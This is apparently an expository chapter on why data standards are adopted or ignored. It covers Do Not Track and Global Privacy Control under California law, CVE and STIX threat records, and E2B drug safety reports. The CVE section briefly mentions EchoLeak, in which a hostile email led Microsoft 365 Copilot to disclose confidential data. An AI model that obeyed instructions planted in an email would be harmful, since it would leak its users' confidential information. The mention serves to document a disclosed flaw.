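Host: news.example
DNT: 1
```

In the Do Not Track header, a 1 means the user is asking the recipient not to track her, and a 0 means she allows tracking. If the header is missing, she has expressed no preference. Browser makers had to add little more than a checkbox to support it.

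The page also loads an invisible image from an advertising company, which receives the same line and has to decide what to do about it. The company may need to record that Ana saw an advert so that it can bill the lamp maker. It would also like to remember her interest in lamps and show her more lamp adverts on a recipe site tomorrow. The company can't tell from the 1 which of these uses she objects to.

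W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), the final specification of the signal, leaves that question to other documents but defines how a website can reply. For example, N means the site isn't tracking the user, and D means it is disregarding her request. A site could therefore follow the protocol while disregarding every request it received.

### Arguing over the meaning of "tracking"

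Ten consumer groups proposed a national Do Not Track list in 2007, similar to the American list of people who don't want telemarketing calls. According to W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013), browser makers began to add the signal in late 2010, partly under pressure from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. A workshop at Princeton followed in April 2011. According to CITP's *Web Tracking and User Privacy Workshop*, many attendees wanted to take part in deciding the future of privacy on the web. W3C, which later standardised the common trace header, then set up a working group that first met in September.

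Former participants listed on W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group* page include people from Microsoft, Adobe, the audience-measurement company Nielsen and the Network Advertising Initiative, as well as academics and privacy advocates. The group had around 100 members by early 2013, according to a press report on the website of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. In *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, Tene and Hughes (2014) drew on interviews with participants. They found the rules on representation vague and thought the cost of joining might have favoured richer organisations.

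Members couldn't agree on what "tracking" meant. An issue from the group's first month, W3C's *What is the definition of tracking?* (2011), sets out two meanings. Under one, the news site tracks Ana when it records which of its own articles she reads. Under the other, only a company that follows her from the news site to the recipe site is tracking her. The issue's page links to more than 220 emails. Tene and Hughes wrote that after more than two years of discussion, the group had still not defined the term.

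The group eventually chose a version of the second meaning. W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019) describes how recipients should behave. Under its rules, the news site may keep its own records but may not pass them to the advertising company. The company may not connect Ana's visits to different sites unless she consents or it permanently removes anything that could identify her. It may still collect data to bill advertisers, detect fraud, fix errors and limit how often she sees the same advert.

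Those exceptions worried consumer advocates because companies wanted to keep the data for so long. At a meeting near Boston in February 2013, industry representatives said they needed the detailed addresses of the pages people visited, and wanted to keep them for years to detect fraud, a year to prove they had shown the adverts, and up to seven years to satisfy accounting law. On those terms, a company could have obeyed Ana's signal and still held a record of the lamp review seven years later.

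The group's aims became more modest over time. The October 2012 draft was meant to define what a DNT preference means (W3C, 2012). The January 2014 draft carried a warning that it did not represent a consensus (W3C, 2014). The final text offers a set of practices that a website may claim to follow.

### Microsoft's default and the advertisers' departure

In February 2012 the industry had seemed willing to cooperate. At a White House event, the major browser makers agreed to build DNT into their browsers. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of advertising trade bodies, said it expected to add browser signals to its own opt-out programme within nine months. On 31 May Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the DNT signal by default.

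An advertising company loses little by obeying DNT if one visitor in twenty finds the setting and turns it on, but obeying becomes expensive if a popular browser turns it on for everybody. Default activation also raised an objection of principle, which W3C's final specification repeats. DNT expresses a user's choice, so recipients have no reason to respect it if they think the browser maker chose for the user. The working group agreed in June that browsers should not send the signal by default.

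In October the DAA said it would not require companies to honour signals set by browser makers. More advertising representatives joined the working group that autumn, and in 2013 the DAA and some other members proposed their own text for the compliance rules. The co-chairs rejected it in July in favour of an existing draft. The DAA left the group in September.

Tene and Hughes suggest that Microsoft's decision may have been the "death knell" of a process that was already stagnant. The decision can't be the whole explanation, because websites still didn't adopt DNT after Microsoft stopped turning it on by default in 2015. Tene and Hughes also point out that people had presented DNT as an on/off switch for an entire industry, which raised the stakes of any agreement. Simcoe's study of Internet committees would predict a slow process when the stakes are high.

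W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 because, as Jia (2019) announced, "adoption has not proceeded". Participants disagreed about whom to blame. According to a draft of the closing statement, too few W3C members had been willing to implement the standard, but Seltzer, W3C's strategy lead, thought the problem was a lack of willing websites. Baycloud, one participant's company, complained in *The IABEU's Consent & Transparency Framework fails to meet increasing demand* that advertisers had refused to respect the signal and that browser makers had hardly tried to build the part that let users consent to tracking by particular sites. By 2025 Safari and Firefox had removed DNT.

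### Global Privacy Control and California's law

With GPC turned on, Ana's browser adds this line instead:

```
Sec-GPC: 1
```

GPC makes a narrower request than DNT. It asks a business not to sell or share a person's information, a right Californians have under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), passed in 2018 and amended in 2020. The business may still collect the information and pass it to service providers whose contracts bar them from using it for their own purposes. The Act covers companies with annual revenue of at least $25 million, and smaller ones that handle the data of many Californians or earn most of their revenue from selling it.

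The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), which combines the existing rules with planned changes, requires businesses that sell or share personal information to treat a qualifying signal as a valid opt-out. The signal's provider must make clear to users what the signal does, but a public disclosure is enough. The signal overrides a user's earlier permission for a particular site to sell their data, and the site may tell the user about the conflict.

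California had therefore decided what recipients must do before anyone designed GPC, but its officials still had to determine what counted as a sale. In 2024, the delivery company DoorDash agreed to a $375,000 settlement after giving customers' information to a marketing cooperative, according to the law firm Lowenstein (2026). That counted as a sale because DoorDash received something of value in return.

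### Fines and orders

In August 2022 California's attorney general announced a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, partly because it had not treated GPC signals as opt-outs. Later settlements were larger. The health publisher Healthline settled for $1.55 million in July 2025 and Disney for $2.75 million in February 2026, according to Duball's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*. Disney's opt-outs had not covered all the devices and services linked to a customer's account, and investigators found problems with its handling of GPC, according to Clark Hill's *California Imposes Largest CCPA Fine to Date on Disney*.

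The privacy agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy, also brings cases and announced several in November 2026. *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (CalPrivacy, 2026) covers the largest, a $2.975 million fine for failures that included ignoring opt-out signals. The vehicle maker Polaris agreed to pay $910,986. *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) describes a "Decline All" button on the company's website that triggered a Meta tracking pixel. The same investigation led to Minnesota's first case under its own privacy law.

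The orders that come with these fines may cost companies more than the fines do. Hertz must test its opt-outs every quarter on different browsers, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). When it publishes figures on privacy requests, it must include how many opt-outs came from signals. The clothing retailer Filson paid only $217,987 because it could not afford a multi-million-dollar fine, but it must stop selling data from Californians' devices to advertising technology companies, or sharing it with them, until it can certify that it complies.

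Another law, the Opt Me Out Act, takes effect in January 2027 and requires browsers operating in California to offer an easy-to-use opt-out signal. Browser makers will no longer be free to drop the feature there, as some did with DNT. On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) proposed rules that would explicitly name GPC and require businesses to honour a signal before they load trackers used to sell or share data. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

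### How many websites obey

Researchers can visit a website twice, once with GPC off and once with it on, and compare the results. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) used this method to look for changes in the site's consent string, a short code that records the user's choice for advertising companies. In the older of two industry formats, `1YNN` means that the site has told Ana about her right to opt out and she hasn't used it. When her browser sends GPC's single `1`, the site should change the third character to `Y`, making the string `1YYN`.

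For *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) crawled 7,896 popular websites from California addresses in late 2025. Only about a fifth of the sites they reached offered either string. With GPC on, 46.6 per cent of sites with the older string (610 of 1,310) and 47.2 per cent of sites with the newer one (515 of 1,092) set it to opt-out. Earlier studies, which used different samples, found rates of 12.5, 38 and 50 per cent for the older string and, in April 2024, 15 per cent for the newer one.

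A correct string helps Ana only if it reaches the advertising companies. In the crawl without an opt-out, 82.7 per cent of advertisers on sites that offered the strings never received one. Whichever way the crawler opted out, most sites loaded fewer advertising resources, but only 5 to 7 per cent stopped loading tracking pixels altogether. The companies behind the remaining pixels may be acting legally as service providers, and their contracts are private, so Aziz and Wilson can't say how many sites broke the law. An advertiser's server could also read the GPC line directly, and a crawler would not see that.

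An audit by webXray, whose founder is a former Google privacy engineer, reached harsher conclusions. Its researchers visited more than 7,000 popular sites from a California address. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at 'industrial scale,' survey finds* (2026) reports that Google kept tracking users in 86 per cent of cases despite the signal, Meta in 69 per cent and Microsoft in 50 per cent. Google said the auditors misunderstood its products, and Microsoft said it needs some cookies for operational purposes. As Aziz and Wilson note, the CCPA doesn't restrict cookies as such, so finding one after an opt-out is suspicious but doesn't prove a violation.

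### How much the law explains

GPC has done better than DNT, but legal force isn't the only difference between them. GPC is less restrictive, because companies may still collect data that DNT would have put off limits. It also arrived about a decade later, when websites could buy software that detects the signal and opts users out automatically. Privacy researchers and sympathetic companies designed it, so the advertising industry had no committee in which to delay it. The 47 per cent also can't be compared with a DNT figure, because W3C reported only that DNT adoption was insufficient.

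The dates also complicate the legal explanation. The duty to obey GPC already existed in April 2024, when only 15 per cent of sites set the newer string correctly, so the rule alone was not enough. The improvement by August 2025 might reflect enforcement, better software or a different sample of websites. Most of the fines came after that, so these figures don't show their effect. A better test would send GPC to the same websites on the same day from California and from a state without such a law.

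Still, DNT's failure fits the adoption inequality, because companies lost money by obeying it and W3C could not penalise them for refusing. California can penalise companies that ignore Global Privacy Control, but a large company can easily afford a $3 million fine, so its decision to comply depends largely on how likely it thinks it is to get caught.

GPC makes that fairly likely. Most regulators can now check for themselves whether a website honours the signal, as the privacy officer Daniel Meyerson says in Bloomberg Government's *California Pushes Companies to Bolster Data Sharing Opt Outs*. They can send the signal and watch how the website responds. Incident reports are much harder to check, because a regulator can't cause an accident to test whether a company will report it. It would have to rely on inspections, whistleblowers or complaints from customers like Ana.

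## Vulnerability and threat records: CVE and STIX

In 1999 the security industry began giving each publicly known software flaw a single number, under a scheme called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). MITRE, the non-profit that later abandoned the log format CEE, set up CVE and runs it with US government money. MITRE also helped design Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), a language for describing attacks and the people behind them. A CVE record can consist of a number and a few facts, while a full STIX description of one attack can have hundreds of linked parts. CVE numbers are now nearly universal. Companies have published millions of STIX records, but most contain little beyond a suspicious web address or the fingerprint of a malicious file.

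### One number for each flaw

Before CVE, each security scanner maker used its own names for flaws. A customer with two scanners might see two warnings and not know whether they meant one problem or two. Now both scanners show the same CVE number, which the customer can use to look up the vendor's fix.

EchoLeak, the flaw that let a hostile email extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, is CVE-2025-32711. In outline, Microsoft's record of it contains:

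```
cveId        CVE-2025-32711
assigner     microsoft
affected     Microsoft 365 Copilot
description  (one sentence: AI command injection can disclose information)
references   (a link to Microsoft's advisory)
```

The CVE record doesn't explain why the assistant obeyed the email. But Microsoft's advisory, a researcher's analysis and a customer's list of risks can all use its number, even if they describe the flaw differently. The scheme did need agreement on what counts as one vulnerability. Under its rules, two bugs generally get separate numbers if a programmer could fix one without fixing the other. AI incident databases still have no comparable rule for counting incidents.

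Several hundred organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, assign CVE numbers. Most are software vendors that cover their own products, and others include national response teams and companies that pay researchers for finding bugs. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately. The vendor reserves a number, both sides use it while the vendor prepares a fix, and the vendor publishes the record when it announces the flaw. If the vendor isn't an authority or declines to assign a number, the researcher can ask another authority, and then an authority of last resort.

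Vendors publicise their own mistakes partly because joining CVE gives them the first say over the number, wording and timing of records about flaws in their products. Staying out doesn't keep a flaw secret, because somebody else can number it and describe it. Researchers were already posting flaws on public mailing lists in the 1990s, often without waiting for the vendor. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, joined in 2024 after an outsider had registered an old and fairly harmless curl bug, which a US government database then rated as critical.

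Customers also add some pressure. Their scanners list unfixed flaws by CVE number, and since 2021 US civilian agencies have had deadlines for fixing flaws on a government list that uses the same numbers. In the adoption rule, d is positive because customers want the numbers, and bad publicity adds little to c because the vendor suffers it either way.

The arrangement also lets a vendor describe a flaw in its own product as briefly as it likes, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. Outsiders can dispute a record, but they can't easily add details that only the vendor knows.

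### The funding scare of 2025

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned CVE's board that MITRE's government contract to run the programme would end the next day. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which pays for the programme, extended the contract for eleven months just before it expired.

Within days, board members announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the programme and end its dependence on one government. A response team in Luxembourg launched GCVE, which lets each numbering authority issue numbers without a central body. Existing CVE numbers remain valid in GCVE with a prefix, so users don't have to choose between the two. The European Union opened its own vulnerability database in May, but an EU law had required one since 2022, before the scare.

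CVE attracted would-be successors before its funding ran out, because people were already using CVE numbers every day in thousands of products. Almost nobody would have noticed the end of CEE, and nobody took it over when its funding ended.

CISA wants to keep running the CVE programme, and Andersen made the agency's case in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*. CISA has promised to run it without favouring any vendor and to keep the data free. Its plans also rule out privatising the programme, as SecurityWeek reported, which leaves little room for the CVE Foundation. The eleven-month extension was due to end in March 2026, and CISA was still leading the programme that September.

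Congress may give that role a firmer legal basis. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a proposal to write it into the annual defence bill. By August, agency officials were warning that rigid rules could make the programme harder to adapt (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026). The agency has also had budget cuts, and its head of vulnerability response planned to start another job in November (DiMolfetta, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, 2026).

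The number of reported flaws is growing quickly, partly because AI finds them faster. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported more than 67,000 new CVE records by mid-September. Submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and other details to CVE records, rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. The database's staff now add those details to only some records.

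The experts whom Starks interviewed were politely sceptical of CISA's plan for better records. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on product identifiers, said that a large and growing share of new records has no machine-readable identifier for the affected software. A scanner can't reliably match such a record to the programs on a customer's computers, so a person has to read the description. Many people leave this field empty even though the format is small and its users badly need the identifier.

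### A language for describing attacks

STIX tries to record much more. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, developed it with MITRE, which introduced the first version in 2012. Suppose the shop wants to warn others about the attacker who tried to guess Marta's password. In the current version, 2.1, the core of the warning could look like this, with shortened identifiers and without some compulsory fields:

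```
{"type": "indicator", "id": "indicator--a1",
 "pattern": "[ipv4-addr:value = '203.0.113.7']",
 "pattern_type": "stix", "valid_from": "2026-03-03T09:15:00Z"}

{"type": "intrusion-set", "id": "intrusion-set--b2",
 "name": "Example Group"}

{"type": "relationship", "relationship_type": "indicates",
 "source_ref": "indicator--a1", "target_ref": "intrusion-set--b2"}
```

The first object is an indicator, a pattern that security software can look for, which here is the attacker's address. The second represents a set of attacks that analysts attribute to one group. The third links the two, so a company that sees the address in its logs knows whom to suspect. *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023) lists 18 main types of object, including malware, campaigns, vulnerabilities and recommended courses of action. A vulnerability object can cite a CVE number, so STIX, the rich format,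 relies on CVE, the minimal one, to identify flaws.

TAXII, STIX's companion protocol, carries the records between organisations. A sharing group keeps them in a collection on a TAXII server, and each member's software regularly checks for new ones. The software can then pass the addresses to a firewall without anyone retyping them.

In 2015 the Department of Homeland Security handed STIX and TAXII to OASIS, the consortium that had also approved the OpenDocument Format, to make them international standards that companies and other governments could help shape. An OASIS committee rewrote STIX and published version 2 in 2017. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) explains that the first version used XML and let people nest objects, sometimes several layers deep, which made records hard for programs to read. Two analysts could also describe the same threat with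 different structures. Version 2 uses JSON and keeps objects separate, with links between them, as in the example. The committee also merged CybOX, a separate language for technical details such as files and network traffic, into STIX, according to *Towards Cyber Threat Intelligence for the IoT* (2024).

STIX 2 made records easier to process, but existing users had to migrate from STIX 1. A TAXII server for one version of STIX can't share records in the other, so a provider with customers on both needs two servers. Many providers were still publishing STIX 1 records years after STIX 2 came out.

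### Which fields people fill in

Jin and colleagues collected about six million STIX objects that ten public sources shared between October 2014 and April 2023. Indicators made up 99 per cent of the STIX 1 objects and 95 per cent of the STIX 2 objects. The table shows how often producers filled in some fields of a STIX 2 indicator.

| Field | What it tells the recipient | Indicators with an entry |
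|---|---|---|
| Pattern | What to look for | 100% |
| Description | Anything, in ordinary prose | 92.7% |
| Indicator types | What kind of activity the pattern suggests | 17.1% |
| Kill chain phases | Which stage of an attack it belongs to | 17.1% |
| Created by | Who made the record | 10.2% |
| Valid until | When to stop relying on it | 1.4% |

The pattern is compulsory and the other five are optional. The last one matters because attackers often abandon an address within days, and an innocent company may use it next. A firewall that never removes old indicators will eventually block legitimate visitors.

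STIX 1 had an optional field for a ready-made detection rule, and 3,482 of 3.8 million indicators (0.09 per cent) used it. Not every indicator needs such a rule, since a firewall can block an address without one. But simple patterns are of little use against an attacker who changes address, and more helpful information, such as a description of the attacker's methods, is mostly missing or written in prose.

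About 19 per cent of the data on threat actors also had incorrect values. In one record that Jin and colleagues reproduce, the name of the hacking group Lazarus appears where the name of a malicious program should be.

The redesign did little to make records more complete. STIX 2 records use a larger share of the available fields, but mainly because the new version added simple ones, such as the date of the last modification. Excluding those, producers filled in about as many fields as before. Different sources also used different fields for the same information, probably because each has its own web form with its own options and defaults. If so, the people who design those forms influence the records more than the committee that designed the format.

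Recording everything in a threat report in STIX takes a lot of work. *Time for aCTIon* (2023) converted 204 written threat reports into STIX, which produced 36,100 entities and 13,600 relations, or about 177 entities and 67 relations per report. A company in the middle of an attack is unlikely to spend time on this.

Even careful records leave out details needed to re-enact an attack. *The Procedural Semantics Gap in Structured CTI* (2025) examined the STIX version of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods, because it described campaigns in more detail than the other public collections studied. It still didn't specify the privileges the attacker needed, the settings of each tool or the conditions under which each step works.

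On this evidence, public STIX records contain little useful information, though companies may exchange better ones in private. Many analysts still get their information elsewhere. *Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 69 per cent of threat intelligence teams relied on news and other media.

The speed of sharing varied with the kind of information. About 72 per cent of web addresses appeared in STIX no later than on VirusTotal, a public service that checks suspicious files and links. Fingerprints of malicious files came much later. Only two of the sources shared the first known sample of WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world in 2017, and they took 96 and 109 days to do so.

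### The federal programme

To get companies to share indicators automatically, the US Department of Homeland Security launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016. This free, voluntary service sends indicators between federal agencies, companies and foreign partners in STIX format. The department's inspector general has followed its progress, and the table uses figures from the 2025 report *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

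| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The inspector general's 2024 report covered the 93 per cent fall in volume between 2020 and 2022. One federal agency caused most of the fall by leaving over unspecified security concerns about moving its data into AIS. The collection for federal agencies shrank from 9,484,158 indicators in 2021 to 413,834 in 2022, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

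The report attributed the loss of participants partly to CISA, which had no recruitment strategy and stopped promoting the service in May 2022 without explanation. At least one major organisation found out about AIS only through its own research. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* adds that CISA could not say what AIS cost in 2021 and 2022 because it had not tracked the spending.

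Poor promotion can't fully explain the decline, because participation had already halved by the end of 2021, before CISA stopped its outreach. The missing strategy may explain some of that earlier loss, but users don't usually leave a free, useful service just because nobody advertises it. In 2022 DHS OIG had already found limited progress in improving the quality of the information.

The recovery in 2024 depended on one company, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March and supplied 89 per cent of the indicators in the public collection and 83 per cent of those in the federal one. If it leaves, the total could collapse as it did in 2022. The inspectors also asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied. Those ten found AIS useful, but people who had stopped paying attention to it were probably less likely to answer.

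### Why companies receive more than they contribute

A software vendor can't keep a flaw secret by refusing to take part in CVE, because anyone with a copy of the program can find it. But a company that has been attacked may be the only one that knows, so it can keep the attack secret.

Suppose 100 companies belong to a sharing scheme, and the shop would have to spend €200 in staff time to check the attacker's address, remove any personal details and send it to the others. The warning would save the other 99 members €10 each, or €990 in total, but the shop would gain nothing by sending it, because it receives the other members' warnings either way. Every member is in the same position, so all of them may wait for the others to contribute. If each sent one warning, each would come out €790 ahead.

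Economists call this free-riding. The numbers are invented, and they leave out several drawbacks of sharing. A warning may reveal that the shop had a break-in, or let the attacker know that somebody has noticed. Security companies have another reason to hold back, because they sell this information. Jesus, Bains and Chang observe in *Sharing Is Caring* that most of it comes from specialised businesses with a commercial interest in not publishing it quickly enough to stop an attack.

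A common format saves some typing, which lowers the €200 a little, but it doesn't give the shop a share of the €990. That may be why the redesign of STIX made records tidier but not much more complete.

### What the 2015 Act changed

Companies had long told Congress that legal risks made them afraid to share threat indicators. A customer might sue over the release of personal data, or competitors who exchanged information might face an antitrust case. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removed much of this risk. It protects companies that follow its rules from antitrust liability and from lawsuits over sharing indicators, and it exempts what they send to the government from freedom-of-information laws. In return, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

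WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) notes that the Act protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring their systems but not over operating defensive measures. The Act also doesn't require anyone to share anything.

In the example, the Act would remove a legal cost that comes on top of the €200, but the shop would still lose money by sending the warning. The AIS figures fit this, since participation tripled between 2016 and 2020 and then fell by about two-thirds while the legal protection stayed the same. The Act may have helped the early growth, although the service was also new and free at the time.

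The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has since lapsed twice. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress restored it on 12 November in the bill that ended a government shutdown, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*. It expired again on 30 January 2026, and Congress renewed it four days later until the end of September, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. A stopgap funding bill then extended it to 11 December, as DiMolfetta reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

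The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warns that without the Act companies may share less and the market for some security services may collapse. No such collapse occurred when the Act lapsed. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, said he had not seen "too much change", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. But the lapses were short, and companies had reason to expect a renewal, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a permanent expiry would do.

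In early December 2026 the Act was days from expiring again. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. In November, 35 business groups asked for the longer renewal (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The main opponent is Senator Rand Paul, who wants to attach a free-speech provision that has little to do with indicators.

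### Sharing in small groups

Many security analysts would say that the useful exchanges happen outside STIX, among people who know one another. For example, an analyst at one bank calls a colleague at another, explains what the attacker did and asks for discretion. Chi (2024) points out in *Sharing, Compared* that organisations have invested in technical standards for sharing but often overlook the time people spend on such contacts.

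Small groups can deal with free-riding because members notice who never contributes and can stop sharing information with that company or expel it. Members can also share details they would never publish. The Cyber Threat Alliance requires each member to submit a minimum amount of information, even though its members are competing security companies with a commercial reason to withhold it.

But the Alliance's platform uses STIX. Trust doesn't replace a public format, because a group can't share thousands of indicators a day by telephone. Trust doesn't guarantee quality either. In *The “Big Beast to Tackle”*, Geras and Schreck (2024) interviewed 25 experts and found that organisations want good threat information but may struggle to assess it systematically.

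Private groups also leave most companies out. Ana's shop has no threat analyst to make friends with other analysts and nothing to offer the Cyber Threat Alliance, so it depends on its security vendor to share what it has learned. Outsiders also can't combine what separate groups know. If ten groups each see one attack by the same criminals, all ten may treat it as an isolated case.

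## Incident reports required by law: drug side effects and bank outages

In the EU, the United States, Japan and most other large markets, a drug company that learns of a death its product may have caused must report it, whereas sharing cyberattack warnings is usually voluntary. Most drug companies report in a common electronic format called E2B. Banks also have to report serious outages, but authorities have mostly designed their own forms. A common format for these reports, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), dates only from April 2025, and few authorities use any part of it.

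### A format written by regulators and drug companies

A company that sells a medicine in thirty countries may have to report one patient's illness to regulators in many of them. In 1990 regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), to save companies from repeating tests and paperwork for each market. ICH agreed on the first version of E2B in 1997. Companies help draft its guidelines, but only its regulator members can adopt the final text.

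Drug companies had little reason to resist a common format. The law already required them to report side effects, so refusing the format would not have kept any secret, and each regulator that accepted the E2B format saved them work. They also had no customer lock-in to lose, because people don't choose medicines based on the format of safety reports.

Suppose Tomás, who is 58 and lives in Seville, starts taking an invented blood-pressure drug called Examplol. He feels queasy for a few days, then his skin turns yellow and he goes to hospital. His doctor suspects the drug and tells the manufacturer. In simplified form, the company's E2B report might contain:

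```
report number   ES-EXAMPLEPHARMA-00817
reporter        physician, Spain
patient         T.R., male, 58
drug            Examplol, 20 mg daily     role: suspect
drug            paracetamol               role: concomitant
reaction        "felt queasy"   MedDRA: Nausea
                serious: no               outcome: recovered
reaction        "jaundice"      MedDRA: Jaundice
                serious: hospitalisation  outcome: recovering
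```

A real report is an XML file with numbered fields. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) document *ICH E2B (R3) Electronic transmission of individual case safety reports (ICSRs)* also lists sections for test results, published articles and cases involving a parent and child.

The role field separates the suspected drug from the others Tomás was taking ("concomitant"). A reaction is defined as "serious" if it kills or endangers the patient, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, causes a disability or birth defect, or is otherwise medically important. A severe headache may not meet this definition.

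Regulators accept a report as valid if it has only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. Initials or an age can be enough to make the patient identifiable. This low threshold lets a company send an early warning before it has the test results, but it also means that reports with very little detail can be valid.

### Turning "queasy" into a code

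The report keeps the reporter's own words next to a term from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which ICH also owns. MedDRA has five levels. "Feeling queasy" is one of more than 80,000 terms at the most detailed level. It belongs to the preferred term "Nausea", which belongs to a group for nausea and vomiting, then a broader group of digestive symptoms, and finally "Gastrointestinal disorders". An analyst who searches for "Nausea" finds Tomás's report whatever words or language his doctor used.

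Someone still has to choose the term. If one doctor writes "jaundice", another "hepatitis" and a third "abnormal liver tests", their reports get different preferred terms even if all three patients have the same illness. MedDRA provides ready-made searches that collect these terms. Security logs have a similar problem with failed logins, but MedDRA has a permanent staff, funded largely by the companies' subscriptions, who revise the vocabulary twice a year.

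### The slow move from R2 to R3

ICH agreed on version R2 of E2B in 2001 and approved its successor, R3, in November 2012. In R2, a company marked the whole case as serious, so Tomás's report would not have shown whether he went to hospital for nausea or for jaundice. In R3, the company marks the seriousness of each reaction separately. It can also put attachments inside the report instead of sending them separately, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's notice *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports* (2026).

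According to the slides *Implementing ISO ICSR/ICH E2B(R3)*, the EU adopted its own guide to R3 in December 2014. It made the format compulsory in June 2022. The FDA began accepting R3 reports on marketed drugs in January 2024. It planned to require them about two years later, then extended the period by six months and set the date at 1 October 2026, almost fourteen years after ICH approved the format.

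Regulators and companies both had to change their software, even though R2 still worked. ICH published rules for converting reports between the versions, which let some users move before others but also made waiting easier. The format is also complicated. EMA's *ICH guideline E2B (R3) on electronic transmission of individual case safety reports* is 137 pages long, and ICH was still answering questions about it in its *E2B(R3) Q&As* (2025) and issuing training slides in January 2026.

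The FDA could replace R2 without rewriting its regulations, which made the change easier. The regulations require companies to report in an electronic format that the agency can process, while separate guidance and notices name the format. The FDA also adds its own data fields to the common core, as the EU does, so a company can't always send both regulators the same file.

In the US market, a small company can type the same information into a web form instead of building E2B software, according to the FDA. This keeps a common format cheap for firms with only a few reports to send.

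### From a doctor in Seville to a database in Uppsala

Tomás's doctor could have reported to the Spanish authorities, but she called the manufacturer. The company's safety staff write down what she says, choose the MedDRA terms and decide whether the reactions are serious. Tomás went to hospital, so his case counts as serious and they have 15 days to send the report to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects. They would have 90 days for a non-serious case in the EU.

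EudraVigilance passes the report to the Spanish regulator and to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre runs in Sweden. If the company sells Examplol in the United States and the US label doesn't mention jaundice, it also has to send the FDA a report within 15 days. When the hospital later supplies Tomás's blood tests, the company sends an update under the same case number.

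That number stays with the report as organisations pass it on, so a database can detect two copies of the same report. It doesn't help if the hospital pharmacist has separately told the Spanish authorities about Tomás, because her report gets a different number. He is then counted as two cases until somebody notices that the age, drug and dates match.

### Millions of reports with gaps

VigiBase holds more than 40 million reports, and the FDA receives about two million a year. E2B has been very widely adopted, but the contents of the reports are less impressive.

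In a 2014 paper, Tomas Bergvall and colleagues at the Uppsala centre scored the completeness of reports that VigiBase received between 2007 and January 2012. A report lost points if it lacked clinically useful facts such as the dose, the patient's age, the outcome or how long after taking the drug the reaction began. The median score was 0.41 out of 1, and 13 per cent of reports scored above 0.8. Among countries with more than 1,000 reports, Italy did best, with 65 per cent above 0.8. Such a gap between countries using similar fields suggests that how people collect reports matters a great deal. The figures predate R3, so they don't show whether the newer version has helped.

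Duplicate reports can badly distort a small set of cases. When FDA researchers looked at 141 reports of a blood disorder in people who had taken quinine, they found 28 duplicates. The rate across the whole database may be much lower, but investigators usually work with small sets like this one.

Most side effects never reach a database. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of reports with an estimate of how many reactions had occurred. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94 per cent, or 85 per cent in studies of particular serious reactions. Companies must report the reactions they learn of, but they learn of one only if a doctor, pharmacist or patient suspects the drug and tells someone.

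Some companies have also failed to pass on reports they held. In 2012 British inspectors found about 80,000 reports that Roche had collected through a patient support programme in the United States but had never assessed to see whether regulators should receive them. More than 15,000 concerned patients who had died, perhaps often of the illness they were taking the drug for. EMA later concluded that the missed reports didn't change its view of the drugs' benefits and risks. The failure came before the stage at which Roche would have filled in an E2B form, so the format didn't cause it. In 2026 the FDA's database began to accept a code that marks a report as coming from a patient support programme, which will make such reports easier to find once companies have sent them.

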